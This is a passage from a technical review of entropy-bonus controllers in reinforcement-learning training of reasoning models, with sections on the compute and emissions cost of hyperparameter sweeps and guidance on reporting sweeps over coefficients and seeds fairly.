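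Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and separately on harder competition problems. A larger bonus raised accuracy on the competition problems and lowered it on the word problems. Answers grew longer on both, which perhaps helps with hard problems but only adds chances for mistakes on easy ones. At λ = 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both sets and the answers became much longer.

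This sensitivity makes a comparison with "GRPO plus an entropy bonus" hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues set λ = 0.001 for their entropy-bonus baseline, which scored an average of 44.5 over five tests, against 44.2 with no bonus. They report that this coefficient did little or nothing to control entropy, and that entropy exploded at 0.005, the other value they tried. They report nothing in between, so a value such as 0.002 might have done better.

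### Why the usable range is so narrow

Answer length is one possible explanation. The model receives the reward once per answer but the entropy bonus at every token. For a 5,000-token answer with λ = 0.005, raising the average entropy by 0.04 adds 0.005 × 5,000 × 0.04 = 1 to the objective, as much as getting the answer right. At λ = 0.0001, the same gain would require a rise of 2, ten times the average entropy of a typical reasoning model. GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes these figures somewhat, but not the dependence on length. If answers to one dataset are twice as long as answers to another, the bonus counts for twice as much relative to the reward, which could explain some of the reversals between datasets. Neither He and colleagues nor the Magistral researchers tested this.

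The failure may also spread further in longer answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that one odd token makes the model less certain about the next, so uncertainty builds up over the answer.

A second explanation is the size of the vocabulary. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, start from the rate at which entropy changes with the probability of one token, −(1 + log π). This is −0.9 for a token with probability 0.9 and 12.8 for a token with probability one in a million. In Qwen2.5, fewer than five tokens typically have a probability above one in a million. Nearly the whole vocabulary therefore consists of tokens for which this factor is large. Hu and colleagues add up its size over the unlikely tokens and show that, for any probability threshold δ and vocabulary size V, the sum is at least

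$$\Big(V-\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\,\big|1+\log\delta\big|$$

and that the bonus applies this pressure again at every token of the answer.

The sum exaggerates the problem because a network adjusts scores, which it then converts into probabilities, and changing an unlikely token's score barely changes its probability. The entropy H changes with the score of a token of probability π at a rate of −π(log π + H), which is about 0.00000002 when π is one in a billion. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sum leaves out this step. The corrected formula may explain why explosions come suddenly. The push on an unlikely token is tiny at first but grows almost in proportion to the token's probability, so the process can speed itself up.

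Their experiment is better evidence than the calculation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model scored 57.9% without a bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the full vocabulary and 58.1% with a bonus restricted to the more likely tokens. Leaving out the unlikely tokens removed the harm, but the bonus then gave almost no benefit. This is still weak evidence, because each score averages only eight answers per problem and random sampling alone could produce a gap of nearly five points.

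Jiang and colleagues also restrict the bonus to the more likely tokens and to the positions where the model is most uncertain. Instead of rewarding entropy without limit, they penalise its squared distance from the initial entropy. Their method scored 46.1 on average, against 44.5 for the ordinary bonus. The distance penalty mattered most. When they kept both restrictions but went back to rewarding entropy without limit, entropy rose far too high even at λ = 0.0001. This suggests that ignoring unlikely tokens isn't enough to make a fixed bonus safe.

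A third explanation, from Verma, is that the tendency to collapse changes in strength during training while a fixed bonus does not. A λ that balances it at step 50 might be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400. Two versions of the search model with a fixed bonus went wrong in one direction or the other, and Verma concludes that no fixed value is stable, which is too strong as a general rule. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed bonus raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 46.0 to 48.8, and He and colleagues' early trial also improved with one. But a changing tendency is still consistent with He and colleagues' finding that a coefficient which worked in one setup failed on a partly trained model.

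### Skywork's controller

He and colleagues decided to adjust λ during training. Their controller has a target entropy of 0.2 and a step size of 0.005, and it stores a coefficient c that starts at zero. At each training step it does the following:

1. It measures the average entropy of the answers that the model has just written.
2. If the entropy is at or below 0.2, it sets λ = c for this step. If the entropy is above 0.2, it sets λ = 0.
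3. It adds 0.005 to c if the entropy was below the target, and subtracts 0.005 if it was above.

For example:

| Step | Measured entropy | λ used | c afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

The example assumes that c cannot go below zero. The published update has no such floor, although He and colleagues require λ to be non-negative. Without a floor, c would fall far below zero if entropy stayed above the target for a long time at the start, and the bonus would then start much too late.

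Soft actor-critic treats the entropy target as a constraint, so its automatic tuning changes λ in proportion to the distance from the target. Skywork's rule depends only on whether entropy is above or below the target, and it switches the bonus off completely when entropy is above. A single step of 0.005 brings λ to a value that made entropy explode in the fixed sweep, but the controller can use such large values because it applies them only while entropy is low.

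He and colleagues tested the controller with four gradient steps per batch, the setup in which entropy had collapsed. It prevented the collapse and raised accuracy, but entropy was unstable. They advise against using the controller with so many steps, but found it acceptably stable with one or two.

The controller's benefit is less clear with one gradient step. The reference run for the experiments on collapse used one step and no bonus, and it scored 69.2% and 53.3% on the two AIME tests and 50.5% on programming, an average of 57.7%. The released 7-billion-parameter model, which used the controller, averaged 57.5%. The two runs also differed in other ways, so this is not a clean test of the controller, but it suggests that using a single gradient step may achieve much of what the bonus is meant to achieve.

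Hu and colleagues, a separate group, retrained three models with Skywork's method and compared it with GRPO on five mathematics tests. The average score went from 41.2 with GRPO to 40.4 with Skywork's method on Qwen2.5, from 45.0 to 48.0 on its mathematics version, and from 62.5 to 63.5 on a model that already wrote long reasoning. The controller probably helps some models, but it does not dependably improve results.

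### A target tied to the starting entropy

Zhang and colleagues point out that initial entropy differs a lot between models, datasets and sampling temperatures, so a target of 0.2 can mean a large drop in one run and hardly any in another. Their controller works as follows:

1. It measures the entropy at the first training step and sets the target to τ = 0.4 times that value. A run that starts at 0.5 gets a target of 0.2, and one that starts at 1.0 gets 0.4.
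2. At each later step it compares the current entropy with the target. It raises a global coefficient α by η = 0.005 if the entropy is too low and lowers it by 0.005 if the entropy is too high, but never below zero.
3. For each question it computes g, the share of the model's answers that were correct, and sets

$$\lambda(q)=\alpha\cdot\frac{\max(0,\;\rho-g)}{\rho},\qquad \rho=0.2$$

With 16 answers per question, a question with no correct answers gets the full coefficient α, one with two correct answers gets 0.375α, and one with four or more gets no bonus.

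The last rule conflicts with the approach of He and colleagues, who remove groups in which every answer is wrong. Only the bonus changes the model on those questions, and they think the extra weight on the regulariser makes training less stable. Zhang and colleagues give these groups the largest bonus. Their highest average in a sweep over ρ, 55.8 on the 8-billion-parameter model, came from ρ = 0, which gives a bonus only to questions with no correct answers. The global controller may keep training stable in this case, since it reduces α whenever the overall entropy gets too high.

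A fixed bonus has one hyperparameter. Skywork's controller has two, the target and the step size, and Zhang and colleagues' controller has three, τ, ρ and η. The extra hyperparameters do not necessarily require more tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, average accuracy stayed between 53.1 and 55.4 as τ rose from 0.2 to 1.2, whereas in He and colleagues' experiments a fivefold change in a fixed λ moved entropy from collapse to explosion. Zhang and colleagues also used their controller on another dataset and on an older Qwen model without changing its settings. It learned faster early on than GRPO with a raised clipping limit and stayed ahead, but its final accuracy was sometimes only comparable to plain GRPO's. Zhang and colleagues did not sweep η, so its influence is unknown.

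### How large the gain is

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four mathematics tests. Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025, was the strongest of the existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tried. It limits updates on the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy, rather than adding an entropy bonus.

| Test | GRPO, 4B | Clip-Cov, 4B | New controller, 4B | Clip-Cov, 8B | New controller, 8B |
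|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.7 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 59.9 | 65.9 | 70.2 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH500 | 80.5 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.4 | 89.4 |
| Average | 43.9 | 50.1 | 51.1 | 55.0 | 55.4 |

The new controller beats plain GRPO by 7.2 points on the smaller model and 9.4 on the larger, where GRPO averaged 46.0. It beats Clip-Cov by 1.0 point on the smaller model and 0.4 on the larger. On the smaller model, its net lead over Clip-Cov comes entirely from AMC 2023, a test of about 40 questions, and Clip-Cov is ahead on two of the other three tests.

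Zhang and colleagues list one setting for each baseline, with no sign of a search. For their own controller on the 8-billion-parameter model, they report eight values of τ and six of ρ, 13 different settings in all, scored on the same four tests as the main comparison. Only one of the eight values of τ, the chosen 0.4, beat Clip-Cov's 55.0. Setting ρ to 0 did better than their default, so they did not simply report their highest score, but a similar search for Clip-Cov might well have closed the gap of 0.4 between the two methods.

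Clip-Cov's results elsewhere also suggest that its settings matter. Jiang and colleagues found it slightly worse than their unregularised baseline (43.0 against 44.2), and Hu and colleagues found it worse than GRPO on the standard Qwen2.5 model (39.3 against 41.2). Clip-Cov was therefore the strongest baseline in one paper but among the weaker ones in these two, though the results don't contradict one another because the models and datasets differed.

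The choice of checkpoint introduces another bias. Zhang and colleagues scored each model on AIME 2025 every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest score. AIME 2025 is also one of the four tests, so its scores are too high for every method, just as the best of several noisy settings looks better than it is. The bias may be larger for methods whose accuracy fluctuates more, because their highest score is likely to be further above their typical score.

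### Sampling seeds and training seeds

Two kinds of randomness affect these scores. The sampling seed determines which answers a trained model writes during a test. The training seed determines the order of the training problems and the answers the model writes and learns from. Testing one model many times reduces the sampling noise, but it doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out.

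Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine published models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. Accuracy on the small tests varied by 5 to 15 points. They describe these figures as standard deviations, but on a 30-question test the standard deviation of a single run cannot exceed 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. They recommend averaging at least ten test runs. Running one model on a different computer cluster also changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

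They then tested published 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models under identical conditions. Many scored well below their original reports on AIME 2024, and their improvements over their starting model were within that model's variation between seeds. Reinforcement learning that started from ordinary models did better, although the results often fell short of versions trained on worked examples. The study predates the controllers, so it provides no direct evidence about them, but it shows that the way a model is tested can produce gains of several points on AIME.

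If each score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison averages 32 answers per question, their default for a related measure, sampling noise gives the difference between two methods' four-test averages a standard deviation of at most about 1 point. The 0.4-point lead on the larger model is well within that. The 1.0-point lead on the smaller model is about equal to that limit, so it might be real but could easily be luck. The improvements of 7.2 and 9.4 points over GRPO are much too large to come from sampling, but this calculation doesn't show whether they exceed the variation between training runs.

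Zhang and colleagues fixed their training seeds and report no repeated training runs. Fixing a seed makes a run easier to reproduce, but it does not make a comparison fair, because the models write different answers once their updates differ. Hu and colleagues say that repeating the whole training run with different seeds would be the informative measurement but is too expensive at their scale. He and colleagues' reference run took 2,700 steps on 32 processors.

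The number of repeats needed depends on how much results vary between training runs. If the standard deviation is 1 point, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point requires about 17 runs of each method. If it is 0.5, five or six runs of each are enough. Readers cannot estimate this variation from a paper that reports only one run of each method.

Testing on several models partly substitutes for repeated runs, since each model needs its own training run. Hu and colleagues' method, which lowers entropy within groups of answers that share a random number in the prompt, had a higher average than GRPO on all four models they tried, by 0.2, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.9 points. If the method made no difference, it would still come out ahead on all four one time in 16. Zhang and colleagues' controller beat Clip-Cov on both models where they compared the two, which would happen one time in four if the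 two were equally good. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but on those they compared the controller only with GRPO and the raised clipping limit.

### Leaving out the KL penalty

The Skywork and Magistral researchers, Jiang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all left out the KL penalty, or set its coefficient to zero, in their main experiments. He and colleagues tested this choice by training a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL coefficient of 0.001 in a first stage, then continuing with longer answers, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, the model moved quickly back towards the reference and its AIME accuracy hardly improved, while accuracy kept rising without it. The same coefficient had allowed the model to move away from the reference in the first stage, so the penalty's strength relative to the reward seems to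 have changed between stages, as the entropy bonus's did.

They tried only one non-zero value, so a smaller penalty might have done no harm. The Magistral researchers also found that the penalty mostly held training back, and they did not think it justified the extra computation of keeping a second copy of the model as the reference. Both results agree with Ackermann and colleagues' finding that the penalty brings little benefit when a rule checks the answers. Kaddour's small experiments, in which the penalty greatly improved GRPO, took several passes over each batch, whereas He and colleagues took only two gradient steps per batch. The best KL coefficient may therefore depend on how many updates each batch of answers gets.

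## Measurements of compute and energy spent on tuning

Researchers who test only one or two values of λ with a single seed usually do so to save compute. A few multiplications are enough to estimate how much compute tuning takes.

### From runs to emissions

$$\text{runs}=\text{algorithms}\times\text{tasks}\times\text{settings}\times\text{seeds}$$

$$\text{energy (kWh)}=\text{runs}\times\text{hours per run}\times\text{power (kW)}\times\text{overhead}$$

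$$\text{emissions}=\text{energy}\times\text{carbon intensity}$$

Power is the average draw of the hardware one run occupies. Overhead is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers, so a value of 1.2 means cooling and other losses add 20%. Carbon intensity is the CO₂-equivalent the local grid emits per kWh.

Suppose a paper compares two algorithms on five tasks, with 20 settings per algorithm and five seeds per setting, for a total of 1,000 runs. If each run takes two hours on a GPU drawing 300 W, and overhead multiplies the energy use by 1.2, the sweep uses 720 kWh. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for controlling power grids, reports a carbon intensity of 0.275 kg per kWh for its computers. At that rate, the sweep's carbon emissions would be about 200 kg.

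In a grid search, each extra hyperparameter multiplies the number of training runs by the number of values tried for it. Four hyperparameters at five values each make 625 settings, and a fifth makes 3,125. A method that adds a second regularisation coefficient to a baseline therefore takes five times as many runs to sweep on the same grid. Running each setting with several seeds multiplies the number of runs again.

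The location of a sweep can affect its emissions as much as its size. According to *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026), the same experiment can emit up to 30 times more CO₂ on one electricity grid than on another. The checklist also calls for counting every experimental run, because counting only the final model understates the project's energy use and emissions.

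### GPU time in published sweeps

Adkins and colleagues used about 4.5 GPU-years, or 39,400 GPU-hours, for their study of PPO. Each of the 4.4 million runs lasted three million steps but took an average of only 32 seconds of GPU time, because the simulated robots and the training both ran on the GPU. Testing one more hyperparameter at five values would have raised the total to 22.5 GPU-years. Using three seeds per setting instead of 200 would have cut the total to about 590 GPU-hours but measured sensitivity much less accurately.

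The nearly one million GPU-hours that Omi and colleagues used for JumpStart come to about six per policy.

Ashlag and colleagues ran their robustness experiments on a single desktop GPU. On a small grid maze, the main comparison of three methods with 25 seeds each took about 12 hours. The sweep over the regularisation coefficient λ took another day, which tripled the compute time for that experiment. On a second task, in which a simulated arm pushes a puck, the main runs took a day, and the ablations and coefficient search took two more. Experiments left out of the paper took about a week. In total, the main comparisons took 1.5 of roughly 11.5 days.

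The table converts these totals into energy and emissions. The three GPU rows are estimates that assume 300 W per GPU, no overhead and 0.275 kg of emissions per kWh. The *RL2Grid* row covers work on CPUs. Its emissions figure is the researchers' own estimate, and its energy figure is calculated from that estimate.

| Study | Compute | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL2Grid* | 720 hours | 76 kWh | 21 kg |
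| Ashlag and colleagues | about 276 GPU-hours | 83 kWh | 23 kg |
| Adkins and colleagues | 39,400 GPU-hours | 11,800 kWh | 3,300 kg |
| Omi and colleagues | nearly 1,000,000 GPU-hours | 300,000 kWh | 82,500 kg |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A GPU may draw much less than 300 W when a run leaves it partly idle, but the rest of the computer and the data centre add to the total. On a grid that emits 0.73 kg per kWh, as in the Atari study below, the emissions would be 2.7 times higher.

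### Measured energy

Researchers began to pay attention to the compute and energy spent on tuning after a 2019 study by Strubell and colleagues found that improvements in the accuracy of language processing had required a great deal of energy. Measurements for reinforcement learning are still rare.

Gardner, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Greener Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained seven algorithms on ten Atari games for one million steps each, on one workstation that did no other training at the time. They read the energy counters built into the processor and the power sensor on the GPU, and estimated emissions from live data on the local grid. ARS, the simplest of the seven, tries random changes to the policy and needs no gradients. The last column of the table is the reported energy divided by the reported time.

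| Algorithm | Time (seconds) | Reported energy (kWh) | Implied power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 384 | 2.8 | 27 |
| TRPO | 692 | 11.0 | 57 |
| DQN | 694 | 11.6 | 60 |
| PPO | 1,064 | 12.5 | 42 |
| A2C | 970 | 14.2 | 53 |
| QR-DQN | 777 | 15.9 | 74 |
| Recurrent PPO | 1,586 | 23.3 | 53 |

The energy figures cannot be right if the times are for whole runs, as the paper's discussion implies. A workstation with one GPU draws well under 1 kW. At 400 W, the PPO run would use about 0.12 kWh, a hundredth of the reported amount. Dividing all the energy figures by a hundred would not correct them, because the implied power for A2C is 6 kW on one game and 147 kW on another. The abstract also misstates the savings, reporting that ARS used 24% less energy than DQN when in the results it used 24% as much.

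ARS probably used the least compute, since it used the least energy on all ten games and took the shortest time on nine. Like the other algorithms, it learned little on some games, and on Pong every algorithm finished close to −21, the worst possible score. Gardner and colleagues rank the algorithms by reward per kWh, which can favour a method that uses little energy and learns almost nothing.

The running times are still useful for planning a fair comparison. Recurrent PPO, a version of PPO with memory, took more than twice as long per run as DQN, so testing 50 settings of each would give recurrent PPO more than twice the compute. Researchers could match the number of runs or the hours, and the two choices can favour different algorithms.

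Gardner and colleagues used default settings and one seed throughout, so they measured the energy used by final runs but not by tuning. Multiplying their figures by the number of runs in a sweep gives the energy used for tuning only if the settings do not affect the energy per run. In *Uncovering Energy-Efficient Practices in Deep Learning Training*, Yarally, Cruz and colleagues (2023) trained small image classifiers with different optimiser settings and found that the energy per run typically varied by only about 1%. In *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many hyperparameters do affect energy use, also with image models. One reason for the disagreement is that Yarally and colleagues fixed the length of training, while Wang and colleagues varied it along with the learning rate and other values.

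In reasoning training, λ can change how much compute a run uses. Zhang and colleagues saw longer answers with a larger entropy bonus, and longer answers take more time to generate and to learn from. A sweep over λ may therefore use more compute than the baseline run's compute multiplied by the number of runs.

### Language models

Gardner and colleagues cite an estimate of 39.3 million GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 language model, about 40 times the total for JumpStart. A sweep over λ does not repeat the pretraining, because every run can start from the same pretrained model, but each run still uses a lot of compute.

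If a run on 32 GPUs, the scale of He and colleagues' reference run, takes 100 hours, it uses 3,200 GPU-hours. Testing five values of λ with five seeds each would then use 80,000 GPU-hours, twice as much as the 4.4 million runs in the PPO study. Detecting a one-point gain can take 17 runs per method, in which case comparing two methods would use about 109,000 GPU-hours before any tuning. A result from one seed is no more reliable because the run used a lot of compute, and readers of a paper that reports only the final run cannot tell how many failed runs came before it.

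### Searching with fewer runs

A grid search trains every combination of a few chosen values, while a random search draws each value from a range. With 27 runs and three hyperparameters, a grid search tests three values of the regularisation coefficient λ and a random search tests 27. If λ matters much more than the other two, random search samples it much more finely for the same energy. Neither method was clearly better in Yarally and colleagues' experiments on two image datasets.

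Bayesian optimisation, the model-based search that the study tested, did better than both. It fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far, predicts the accuracy of new ones and picks the candidate most likely to beat the best result. It came close to its best accuracy after about 27 of 64 rounds on average, so stopping there would have saved nearly 60% of the energy. But the study scored each setting by the best of eight repetitions, which rewards lucky runs. Reinforcement learning is usually noisier than image classification, so the savings may not carry over. In Omi and colleagues' sweeps, though, stopping at 50 of the 200 trials would have saved 75% of the compute and kept most of the gain in score.

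Another approach is to stop poor runs early. Successive halving trains many settings briefly, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer and repeats until one is left. For example, a search could train 16 settings for a sixteenth of a full run each, then continue the best eight to an eighth, the best four to a quarter, the best two to a half and the best one to a full run. This would use as much compute as three full runs, instead of the 16 needed to train every setting fully.

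Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Spend More to Save More (SM2)*, measured the GPU energy used by this kind of search. The search compared eight batch sizes (the number of examples per update) and adjusted the learning rate as it ran. The last column gives a rough estimate of the energy needed to train with every batch size in full, calculated as eight times the energy of one ordinary run.

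| Model | One ordinary run (Wh) | Search (Wh) | Eight ordinary runs (Wh, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 26.0 | 49.7 | 208 |
| Household energy forecaster | 16.4 | 28.0 | 131 |
| Text model | 69.4 | 48.5 | 555 |

The search used between 9% and 24% of the estimated energy of eight full runs. For the text model, it used less energy than one ordinary run, presumably because it found a more efficient batch size. When Geißler and colleagues also counted energy in deciding which settings to drop, the search used 8% to 47% less energy, but the text model's predictions got worse.

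Early stopping is risky for λ in particular, because the coefficient affects how quickly a policy learns as well as how well it finally performs. A small λ can make soft actor-critic learn quickly at first and then get stuck, so successive halving could discard the better λ before its advantage appeared. Early stopping is safer for obvious failures, such as the entropy explosion that took only 40 steps in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, though a collapse that develops over hundreds of steps takes longer to spot.

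Researchers can also use fewer seeds per setting. Patterson and colleagues' benchmark uses three tuning runs per setting on each task, then 250 runs of the best shared setting on each task. With 625 settings and five tasks, this would take 10,625 runs per algorithm, compared with 625,000 in the PPO study. It would estimate the shared-setting score well, but not the sensitivity.

### Faster code

Faster implementations shorten each run without changing the search. Jackson and colleagues' implementations of offline algorithms trained on average 131.5 times as fast as those in OfflineRL-Kit and 74.8 times as fast as those in CORL, two leading libraries. A six-hour run in CORL would therefore take about five minutes. The energy saving is probably smaller, since faster code often keeps the GPU busier. If the power rose from 100 W to 300 W, a run that was 75 times faster would use one twenty-fifth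 of the energy. The GPU load in Yarally and colleagues' training runs was only 40% to 60%, so there is often room for faster code to use more of the GPU.

Jackson and colleagues' evaluation method also avoids retraining, because it uses the same set of 20 policies for every tuning budget. They suggest that researchers with little compute use it on a wider range of tasks.

### The case for and against large public sweeps

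Adkins and colleagues call sweeps and per-task tuning the most expensive and environmentally damaging parts of reinforcement-learning research. They defend their own sweep by arguing that understanding sensitivity should lead to algorithms that need less tuning.

Omi and colleagues offer a more direct way to save compute, since they released every trained policy with its settings and scores. Suppose a paper compares a new method with five baselines on 12 datasets and tunes each baseline with 50 trials per dataset. At six GPU-hours per run, the baselines take about 18,000 GPU-hours. If researchers reused the released results instead, the compute saved would match the compute used for JumpStart after about 55 such papers. Many papers would never have tuned their baselines so thoroughly, and for them the released results save little compute but make the comparison fairer.

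Omi and colleagues trained a model to recommend three of the ten algorithms based on features of the dataset, such as its source and episode length. On types of task it had not seen, its recommendations included the best algorithm 63% of the time, against 47% for the three algorithms with the highest average scores. Tuning three algorithms instead of ten would cut compute by roughly 70%, with some risk of missing the best one.

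However, very few groups could produce such a sweep. A laboratory with eight GPUs would need about 14 years to repeat JumpStart. It would need about a year to add one new algorithm on the 57 continuous datasets with 200 trials on each. If reviewers came to expect that, small groups could not publish new algorithms. With 25 trials per dataset, the work would take about six weeks, but the new algorithm would be compared with baselines tuned with eight times as many trials.

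A group that has the compute for only 25 trials could use the released trials to estimate what each baseline typically achieves on the same budget. It would draw 25 of the baseline's 200 trials at random, take the best, and repeat this many times. This works for trials from a random search. Omi and colleagues also used a model-based search, in which later trials depend on earlier ones, so random draws from those trials would make the baseline look better than a real search of 25 trials would. Using the first 25 trials instead would avoid this.

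The results also go out of date. A released policy can be tested again under a new scoring rule, but a change to the simulator or the dataset can require new training. JumpStart's scores, for example, are not directly comparable with those of papers that used the older D4RL datasets. Public sweeps seem easier to justify for established baselines, which many papers reuse, than for a new method that may never be used again. For a new method, a modest search with the same budget for the baseline would use far less compute and still give a fair comparison.

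## How to report a sweep over coefficients and seeds

A modest search can support a fair comparison if the researcher plans it before the first run and then reports all of it.

1. Before looking at any results, write down the range of λ, the other hyperparameters to tune, the number of settings and seeds, and the score that will pick the winner. A researcher who keeps adding values until the new method wins has run a larger search than the paper describes. If the best value may turn out to lie at the edge of the range, decide in advance how far to extend it.
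2. Give the baseline the same number of settings and seeds. If the new method has an extra hyperparameter, try more values of the ones the baseline does have. Otherwise the larger search may produce the gain by itself.
3. Include λ = 0 and retune the learning rate there. Without it, a sweep cannot show whether the regulariser helps, which was the gap in Adkins and colleagues' study of PPO.
4. Choose the settings on one set of seeds and report scores from new ones, because the best score in a sweep is partly luck.
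5. Publish the score at every λ, including runs that diverged. Readers can then see whether a gain holds over a wide range or only at one value.

Some recent work comes close to this. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of expert-guided reinforcement learning, gave every method 30 settings with 20 seeds each, then ran each method's best setting with 100 new seeds on three tasks and 50 on a fourth. Its own method had two extra hyperparameters but got no extra trials. However, the study stopped settings that fell behind after 30% of training, which is risky when λ is being tuned.

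*EMAgnet* (2026) compares algorithms that learn games by playing against themselves, testing 700 settings of each method with three seeds per setting. It notes that any of the methods might still improve with a larger search, which is the right way to limit a comparison like this.

Other papers run their baselines at previously published settings. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for tasks that a baseline's original paper covered. For other tasks, it tried three values of the baseline's main hyperparameter and reported the best result. It tuned its own method the same way, but it chose the best value by the same final score that it reported. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) mostly ran its baselines at the settings their original papers recommended. Each run took at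 most 30 GPU-hours, so trying five values of one baseline's coefficient once each would have taken at most 150 GPU-hours.

### A model table

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know whether an entropy bonus improves PPO on five simulated robots. The researcher tries 20 learning rates for the baseline, where λ = 0, and four learning rates at each of five non-zero values of λ for the regularised version, so both get 20 settings. Each setting runs with five seeds on each robot. For each λ, the researcher keeps the learning rate with the best average performance over the five robots and runs that setting again with 30 new seeds per robot.

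| λ | Best learning rate | Score in the sweep | Score on new seeds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.0003 | 64 | 61 | 59 to 63 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 63 | 61 | 59 to 63 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 65 | 63 | 61 to 65 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 70 | 66 | 64 to 68 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 67 | 67 | 65 to 69 |
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 51 | 50 | 47 to 53 |

We chose λ = 0.003 from the sweep, so the score to report is its 66 on the new seeds. λ = 0.01 did slightly better on those seeds, but switching to it would mean using the same seeds to choose the coefficient and to report its score, which would bring the bias back.

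A second table compares the two algorithms. To get the per-task tuned score, the researcher picks each robot's best setting from the sweep and runs it on new seeds too.

| | Baseline | With entropy bonus | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings tried | 20 | 20 | – |
| Shared-setting score | 61 | 66 | 5 (2 to 8) |
| Per-task tuned score | 68 | 74 | 6 (3 to 9) |
| Sensitivity | 7 | 8 | 1 |

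The whole experiment takes at most 2,200 runs, including 1,000 for the sweep. It supports this conclusion: "On these five robots, with 20 settings per algorithm, PPO with an entropy bonus scored 5 points higher than PPO without one (95% interval 2 to 8) when each algorithm used one setting throughout. Values of λ from 0.003 to 0.01 worked about equally well, and 0.03 was worse than no bonus."

This result does not support the general claim that entropy bonuses improve PPO, because the robots may be unusual and a larger search might help the baseline more. It also does not show that 0.003 is the best value. The sensitivities are nearly the same, so it does not show that the bonus makes PPO easier or harder to tune. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the choice of settings.

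### Reading the curve

A plot can also show the scores on new seeds against λ. A logarithmic axis suits λ because useful values often span several powers of ten. Such an axis cannot include λ = 0, so the baseline appears as a horizontal line with its own interval.

Patterson and colleagues describe several ways to misread these curves. If the highest point is at the end of the range, the best value may lie outside it. If there is one good value between two poor ones, the algorithm may be very sensitive, or the grid may be too coarse to show the real shape. Only testing more values near the peak can show which. The entropy sweep by He and colleagues has this problem, since it has no values between collapse and explosion. A flat curve with only a few points is weak evidence that an algorithm is insensitive. Patterson and colleagues think insensitivity is hard to show convincingly, because it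 takes a wide range, many intermediate values and possibly several tasks.

A curve averaged over tasks can be flatter than the curves for the individual tasks. In the earlier two-task example, algorithm A's average score hardly changes with λ, although its score on each task changes a great deal. Plotting each task as a thin line behind the average would show this. Researchers also need to state in the caption whether they retuned the learning rate at each λ.

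Two scores can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap. Scores of 61 ± 2 and 64 ± 2 overlap, but if the runs are independent, the difference is 3 ± 2.8, which excludes zero. Patterson and colleagues therefore prefer to test the difference directly, and to pair runs that share a seed when this reduces noise. They also point out that a confidence interval describes the average, so it narrows with more runs even if individual runs vary widely. Someone who will train only one policy learns more from a tolerance interval, a range that should contain a stated share of the runs, such as 90%.

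### Score against tuning budget

A reader with time for three trials wants to know what three trials usually achieve. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, estimate this from the trials that a researcher has already run. If a random search produced N scores, the expected best of n trials is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*]=\sum_{v} v\,\Big(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\Big)$$

where P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of the N scores that are at most v. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n are, which is why the share appears to the power n. If no two scores are equal, the i-th lowest gets a weight of (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ.

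Suppose five random settings scored 20, 50, 60, 70 and 75. For n = 2 the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best score is 65.4.

| Trials, n | Formula by Dodge and colleagues | Average over all distinct sets of n trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 69.4 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

The last column corrects a bias in the original estimate. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original tends to be too low. Its formula in effect draws trials with replacement, so the same trial can be drawn twice, and the repeat can't raise the best score. Averaging the best score over every set of n different trials removes the bias. The two estimates differ little when N is much larger than n.

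These curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues trained two sentence sentiment classifiers with 50 random settings each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and a neural network did better after that. A neural network run took 39 seconds on a GPU and a logistic regression run took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, so logistic regression would stay ahead for longer if the horizontal axis showed time.

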